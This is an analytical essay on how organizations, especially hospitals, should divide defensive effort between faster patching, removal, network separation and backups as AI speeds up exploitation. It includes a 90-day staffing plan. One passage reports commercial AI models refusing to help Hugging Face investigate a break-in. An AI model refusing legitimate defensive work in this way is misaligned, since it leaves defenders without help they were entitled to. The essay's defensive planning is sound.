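Since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, government agencies, security companies and independent writers have disagreed about how much effort organizations should put into faster patching and how much into barriers such as the firewall setting that protected some cPanel servers. Few say what an organization should give up to do more of either.

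### What the government agencies advise

On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, warned business leaders that AI would transform attacks within months, not years. They listed five actions:

- cut access and outside connections that systems do not need;
- install patches faster;
- deal with old systems that vendors no longer support;
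- require strong logins and limit who can reach critical systems;
- prepare for incidents, because "breaches will occur".

The agencies said none of the five actions was new. They did not rank them or estimate the work involved, so a hospital that can carry out only two gets little help in choosing which.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more specific about what to do first. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, advises organizations to start with internet-facing equipment, then work inwards through cloud services to internal machines. They should switch on automatic updates where they can, and replace old systems they cannot bring back into support. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* adds that the NCSC makes exceptions to automatic updates for safety-critical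 systems.

*The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists eleven actions, five of which should start "this week". One of those five is to require security staff to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Inventory and network separation have a lower priority and start "this month". The Alliance argues that most of the other work will be impossible without agents, but it also calls agents "insecure by default". An organization that followed this order would give powerful new programs access to its systems before it knew what those systems were, so the British order is safer for anyone with a poor inventory.

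The agencies also encourage defenders to use AI, but with more conditions. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends running AI in a test environment with as little access as possible, and having people who can check and fix what it finds. The policy group Aspen Digital warns that a programme "delivers noise without signal" if it hands out AI tools without such people.

Security and AI companies have products to sell, so their advice should be read with more caution. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) suggests using AI models in most of its steps. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security welcomed the British warning in Computer Weekly and recommended remote browser isolation, which Menlo sells. Advice is more convincing when the company has nothing to gain, as when Anthropic tells small organizations that automatic updates are the most effective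 step they can take.

### Patching faster or expecting patches to come too late

The case for faster patching is that attackers mostly use flaws that already have a patch. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the KEV catalogue gained about 400 newly exploited flaws in 2025, of which around 40 were zero-days. An organization that patched at once could have fixed the other 90% before attackers used them. Anthropic recommends patching internet-facing programs within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and automating the work wherever an occasional outage is acceptable.

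Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, told a Dublin conference in November that organizations "can't patch their way out of AI". *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports the figures behind this view, from a public dashboard called the Zero Day Clock, which estimates that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to an attack fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, and predicts that it will fall to a minute in 2027. O'Brien wants organizations to measure how quickly they can mitigate a flaw, rather than how quickly they patch it.

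These averages are hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026, in which half of the flaws were first exploited more than 80 days after disclosure. That should put the average above 40 days, unless many attacks began before disclosure. The two counts probably cover different flaws. O'Brien also points out that attempts on the PHP flaws began 19 minutes after disclosure, but nearly all the early ones failed. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that faster exploits have not so far caused a proportional increase in damage.

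O'Brien's conclusion doesn't depend on the one-minute forecast, however. Even perfect patching would have been too late for the 40 zero-days of 2025, and any one of them could have let an intruder in.

A better argument for limiting damage comes from a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure, in which AI agents worked on their own after the break-in. According to Symantec, the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, began to respond 19 hours later and needed another nine hours to contain it. Better detection could have saved 19 minutes at most. Deciding in advance who may disconnect a system at night takes relatively little effort and can shorten the delay between detection and response. Anthropic also recommends this, along with an exercise that simulates five incidents in the same week.

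Anthropic also distinguishes between defences that make an attack tedious and those that make it impossible. Unusual port numbers, limits on login attempts and codes sent by text message are of the first kind. They used to discourage human attackers, but an AI agent can keep trying all night. Defences of the second kind, such as storing login keys in hardware and removing network connections, should still work. The distinction seems right in principle, but Anthropic gives no measurements to support it.

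The main weakness of this approach is that strong barriers take a long time to build. Anthropic describes full "zero trust", which verifies the origin of every request between systems, as a multi-year programme. Barriers also do little to protect the first system an intruder reaches. If that system holds a hospital's patient records, isolating the hospital's other systems makes little difference. Faster patching therefore matters most for systems that face the internet, and damage limitation matters most for the systems behind them.

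Fast patching also conflicts with many programmers' practice of waiting some days before installing a new version of an open-source component, in case an attacker has tampered with it. The Alliance notes the conflict but leaves organizations to resolve it. One reasonable rule is to keep the delay for new features and waive it for a fix to an exposed system, once someone has confirmed that the fix is genuine.

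### Whether stolen passwords come first

Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec argues in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026) that the discussion of Mythos has distracted defenders. Elze accepts that the model is a real advance, but says most criminals still get in through stolen passwords, phishing, exposed equipment and known flaws, then move around easily because nothing separates one part of the network from another. On this view, an organization should deal with those weaknesses before it worries about unknown flaws.

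The evidence from Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches is mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that 31% of breaches began with someone exploiting a flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, and that flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so Mythos cannot explain the change.

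But that ranking covers only the first step of each breach. Stolen passwords were the first step in 13% of breaches and appeared at some stage in 39%, according to Passwork, a company that sells password software. The Center for Internet Security adds that in 83% of the incidents where intruders gained extra powers, they did so without exploiting a flaw, often through careless settings or accounts with too many rights.

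These figures weaken the claim that passwords are the most common way in, but they support Elze's broader argument. Elze's list includes known flaws and exposed equipment, and securing administrators' accounts hinders an intruder however they got in.

Elze also doubts that defenders can win by trying to "patch a little harder". Elze's example is the theft of card numbers from the memory of shop tills, which went on for years but became less profitable when chip cards and encryption left less to steal. The example is a good one, but the change took years and needed banks, card companies and shops to act together, and a single hospital can't wait for its industry to do the same.

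### Removing connections and replacing old systems

Removing a program or connection protects against both known and unknown flaws. New Zealand's NCSC considers connecting fewer systems to the internet one of the most effective ways to avoid exploits. The Alliance also recommends egress filtering, which restricts the outside computers that a server may contact, and claims that this blocked every public Log4j exploit. It cites no evidence that the filtering blocked all of them, but the mechanism is sound, because these exploits typically made a server fetch code from the attacker's computer.

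The objection to removing a system is that somebody may depend on it. Staff can reduce this risk by switching it off for a week or two before deleting it, so that users can complain while it is still easy to restore.

Old systems are harder to deal with. The Five Eyes agencies call unsupported systems "strategic liabilities". Denise Anderson runs Health-ISAC, through which health organizations share warnings about attacks. She says old systems and outside suppliers are "always going to be the biggest risk". Few people dispute that old systems are risky, but a hospital may need years to replace a scanner, and the new one will have flaws of its own.

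Until then, the hospital has to work around the equipment it cannot patch. Forrester's *Project Glasswing Shows That AI Will Break The Vulnerability Management Playbook* suggests temporary measures such as filtering out known attacks and containing the riskiest machines. Some devices can work without a network. Most of the others need to contact only one or two computers, so staff can block all other connections. A device that needs wide access and cannot be patched should be among the first removed. Temporary measures easily become permanent, so each one needs an end date.

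### The comparison with the Year 2000 repairs

Defenders in 2026 have none of the advantages of the Year 2000 teams, who had a fixed date, a finite number of errors and no adversary. The Cloud Security Alliance still ends its paper by encouraging readers that "We have done this before", and it calls the AI threat "the same kind of problem" as the Year 2000 fault.

The technology writer Anil Dash makes a more careful comparison in *Y2K 2.0* (2026). Organizations everywhere again have to update their systems at once, but this time they don't know which systems are faulty or "what date the new millennium starts". Dash credits the quiet rollover of 2000 to the experts who repaired the systems, which is probably right for large payment systems but much less so for embedded chips. Dash also doubts that installing updates will be enough, and asks whether some devices need to be online and whether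 some tasks need software at all.

Zachary Loeb, a historian of the Year 2000 problem, draws a different lesson in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026), which is mainly about how the fault became so widespread. A federal standard of 1968 and a national one of 1971 allowed programmers to write the year with two digits. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about this in 1971, but two digits remained the norm long after computer memory had become cheap. Loeb worries that banks, telephone networks and energy companies are now adopting AI for the same reason, to save money, and that even people who avoid AI will come to depend on it.

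Loeb's essay does not discuss AI-assisted attacks, so it is not evidence for or against an emergency programme, but it does suggest a problem with the Alliance's plan to use agents in every security task, because defenders would come to depend on them. Aspen Digital describes how Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026. The safety rules of commercial AI models blocked its requests for help, so it had to run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. A security team that plans to use AI in an emergency should test beforehand whether the model will do the work.

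Several Year 2000 methods are still useful, including taking an inventory, sorting systems by the service they support, and writing plans for working without computers. These methods helped even agencies whose repairs were late.

### Measures for a deadline that nobody knows

The entrepreneur Steve Blank, in *Anthropic Mythos*, objects to one-time programmes altogether. Intelligence agencies could recover from Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks by tightening their rules, because the leaks were a single shock. Blank expects the advantage from AI to double about every four months, so a response that is just fast enough today would be 8 times too slow after a year (three doublings) and 64 times too slow after two years (six doublings). He also expects regional hospitals, school districts and water utilities to stay unpatched for years.

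The calculation assumes that the danger grows as fast as the attackers' tools and that defenders do not improve. Early figures suggest slower growth, since the number of exploited flaws rose by only 10% from one half-year to the next. Blank is right, though, that a patching sprint soon loses its effect if new flaws keep arriving faster, as the backlog model shows. The objection is much weaker for other measures. For example, an attacker cannot reach an unplugged scanner over the network, even with a model eight times better.

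The table compares the measures on two points that matter when nobody knows the date.

| Measure | When it starts to help | Effect against unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | When staff use it for other work | None by itself |
| Removal | With each item removed | Strong |
| Automatic updates | With each machine switched over | None until a patch exists |
| Administrator accounts | With each account secured | Limits what an intruder can do next |
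| Network separation | When a whole boundary is closed | Strong, unless the flaw is in the barrier |
| Tested backups | After a successful trial restore | Speeds recovery but does not stop theft |
| Manual fallback | After staff have practised | Keeps some services running |
| Replacing old systems | When the old system is switched off | Partial, since new systems also have flaws |

Suppose two measures each take 90 days and are equally useful once complete, but attackers gain their new ability on day 14. The first gives no protection until it is finished, so the organization is fully exposed for 76 days. The second gives protection at a steady rate, and the remaining gap adds up to:

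76² ÷ (2 × 90) = 32 days of full exposure

This is a good reason to divide long projects into parts that are each useful on their own. If a hospital isolates its scanners first and then starts on its laboratory, isolating the scanners gives it some protection even if it never finishes the laboratory.

### A 90-day plan for a hospital

A hypothetical regional hospital has 1,500 ordinary computers, 120 old medical devices that nobody can patch, and a laboratory system run by an outside company. Its managers set aside 600 staff-days over 90 days, or about nine people working full time. The usual IT staff continue routine maintenance. No study shows how much risk a day of each kind of work removes, so the division below is a judgement.

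- **Inventory, 70 days.** Staff first list everything that faces the internet, using public scanning sites to see what an attacker would see. They then record each old device, who uses it and what it connects to.
- **Removal, 70 days.** They close unused remote-login pages, switch off abandoned servers and delete programs that nobody needs.
- **Automatic updates, 80 days.** They switch on updates for ordinary computers in stages and leave out safety-critical equipment. They keep 25 of these days for updates that go wrong and for emergency patches.
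- **Administrator accounts, 70 days.** They close accounts that nobody needs and give the remaining administrators hardware login keys. Nurses' logins stay as they are, so this work does not slow down care on the wards.
- **Network separation, 130 days.** Twenty of the old devices can work unplugged. Another 90 go into a separate part of the network where they can contact only the computers that collect their results. The last 10 need remote maintenance, so staff open that connection only while the manufacturer is using it.
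- **Tested backups, 90 days.** Staff keep copies that an intruder with an administrator's password cannot delete, and they keep some for at least 90 days, because the cPanel attackers had a 64-day head start. They restore the whole patient record system on spare machines and time how long it takes.
- **Manual fallback, 90 days.** A small team spends 30 days preparing paper forms and telephone lists. Thirty wards and departments then use two staff-days each to practise working without computers.

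Separation gets the most time because nobody can patch the old devices. Backups and fallback together get 180 days because they still help if everything else fails. The hospital also can't assume it could send patients elsewhere. In Health-ISAC's *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, the organization's security chief, Errol Weiss, warns of attacks that disrupt many hospitals at once.

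About 40 of the 600 days concern the outsourced laboratory system, and half of those go to practising how to request tests and receive results by telephone. An attack on such a supplier can seriously harm patients. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which ran pathology services for British hospitals, led to a death. Government Technology's *NHS England writes to suppliers about cybersecurity* lists what the health service asks of suppliers, including prompt patching, strong logins and round-the-clock monitoring. A hospital should ask its suppliers for evidence that they meet these requests. Help Net Security reports that only 23% of the outside suppliers in Verizon's data had fully fixed the gaps in their multi-factor logins. The hospital also needs its own way to cut the connection if an intruder gets into the laboratory company's systems.

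### If the deadline is two weeks or a year away

Nine people can do only 90 staff-days of work in two weeks. If managers double the team to 18, it can do 180 staff-days before the deadline and has 420 left for afterwards. If the deadline is a year away, the hospital has the same 600 staff-days but can also order new equipment.

| Work | 90-day plan | Before a two-week deadline | One-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
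| Inventory | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Removal and replacement | 70 | 40 | 120 |
| Automatic updates | 80 | 25 | 50 |
| Administrator accounts | 70 | 25 | 50 |
| Network separation | 130 | 20 | 160 |
| Tested backups | 90 | 25 | 75 |
| Manual fallback | 90 | 25 | 85 |
| **Total staff-days** | **600** | **180** | **600** |

In the two-week plan, removal gets the largest share because it works at once. Staff list only the internet-facing systems and the old devices. They block those devices from the internet but leave the finer separation until later. They also make and test one protected backup of the patient records. Only the emergency department, intensive care and the laboratory practise the manual procedures. After the deadline, the team would finish the 90-day plan, although it might have to spend some of the 420 days looking for intruders.

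The one-year plan shifts time to replacement and separation. Staff can switch on more of the updates during ordinary maintenance and do some trial restores during planned shutdowns.

Every figure in the two-week column is smaller than the figures beside it, so a hospital that doesn't know its deadline can start with the two-week work. Its ordinary team of nine would need four weeks to do it. If the deadline turns out to be late, the hospital has lost almost nothing, because it had to do that work anyway. But doubling the team takes people off other projects, so managers should do it only if they have good reason to expect attacks very soon.

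### What waits, and who accepts the risk

The 90-day plan postpones replacing the old devices, separating the offices from one another, using AI to search the hospital's own programs for flaws, and adding new features to the record system. The two-week plan also leaves the full inventory, most of the separation and the trial restores of minor systems until after the deadline. The main risk in the one-year plan is that attackers arrive in the second month, when the long projects have hardly started.

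The head of computing can explain these risks but should not accept them alone, because patients bear much of the harm. For each old device that stays connected, the medical director is better placed to compare the danger of an attack with the danger of losing the device. The chief executive should accept the delays to other projects, and the board should accept the risk of the plan as a whole. The board also remains responsible for the laboratory service, because a failure would delay patients' results even if the contract made the supplier pay for it.

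Each decision needs a named person, a reason and a review date. The board should also agree on what would make it change plans, such as attacks on other hospitals with the same equipment. The Five Eyes agencies describe cyber risk as a responsibility of leaders. According to Patient Safety Learning, a June 2026 letter to English hospital trusts said that their plans for a breach should "receive proper scrutiny and assurance". A board with little time could start with the seven outcomes that NHS England's *Board and executive assurance* identifies as having the greatest effect on resilience.

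### Small organizations

A school or a ten-person firm does not have 600 staff-days to divide. Anthropic recommends that organizations without a security team turn on automatic updates for every device and program that supports them, use passkeys or hardware keys on every account that supports them, and choose services that another company runs and patches. According to the trade body techUK, the British government refers businesses to Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme covering the most common attacks, and a free Early Warning service.

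Two people could do the most urgent work in a couple of days. They could switch on updates, protect the email and bank accounts, turn off unused remote access, and copy important files to a drive and unplug it. They should also test the copy by opening a few of its files on another computer.

Moving to a managed service is a bigger decision. Anthropic says it almost always costs less than one incident, but whether it saves money also depends on how likely an incident is. If a managed email service costs $3,000 a year more than the firm's own server and a break-in would cost $50,000, the move pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by more than 6 percentage points. A reduction that large is quite plausible for an old server that nobody has time to patch. After the move, the firm would depend on the provider's security. Outside suppliers played a part in nearly half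 of the breaches Verizon studied, so the firm should still keep its own copy of its data.
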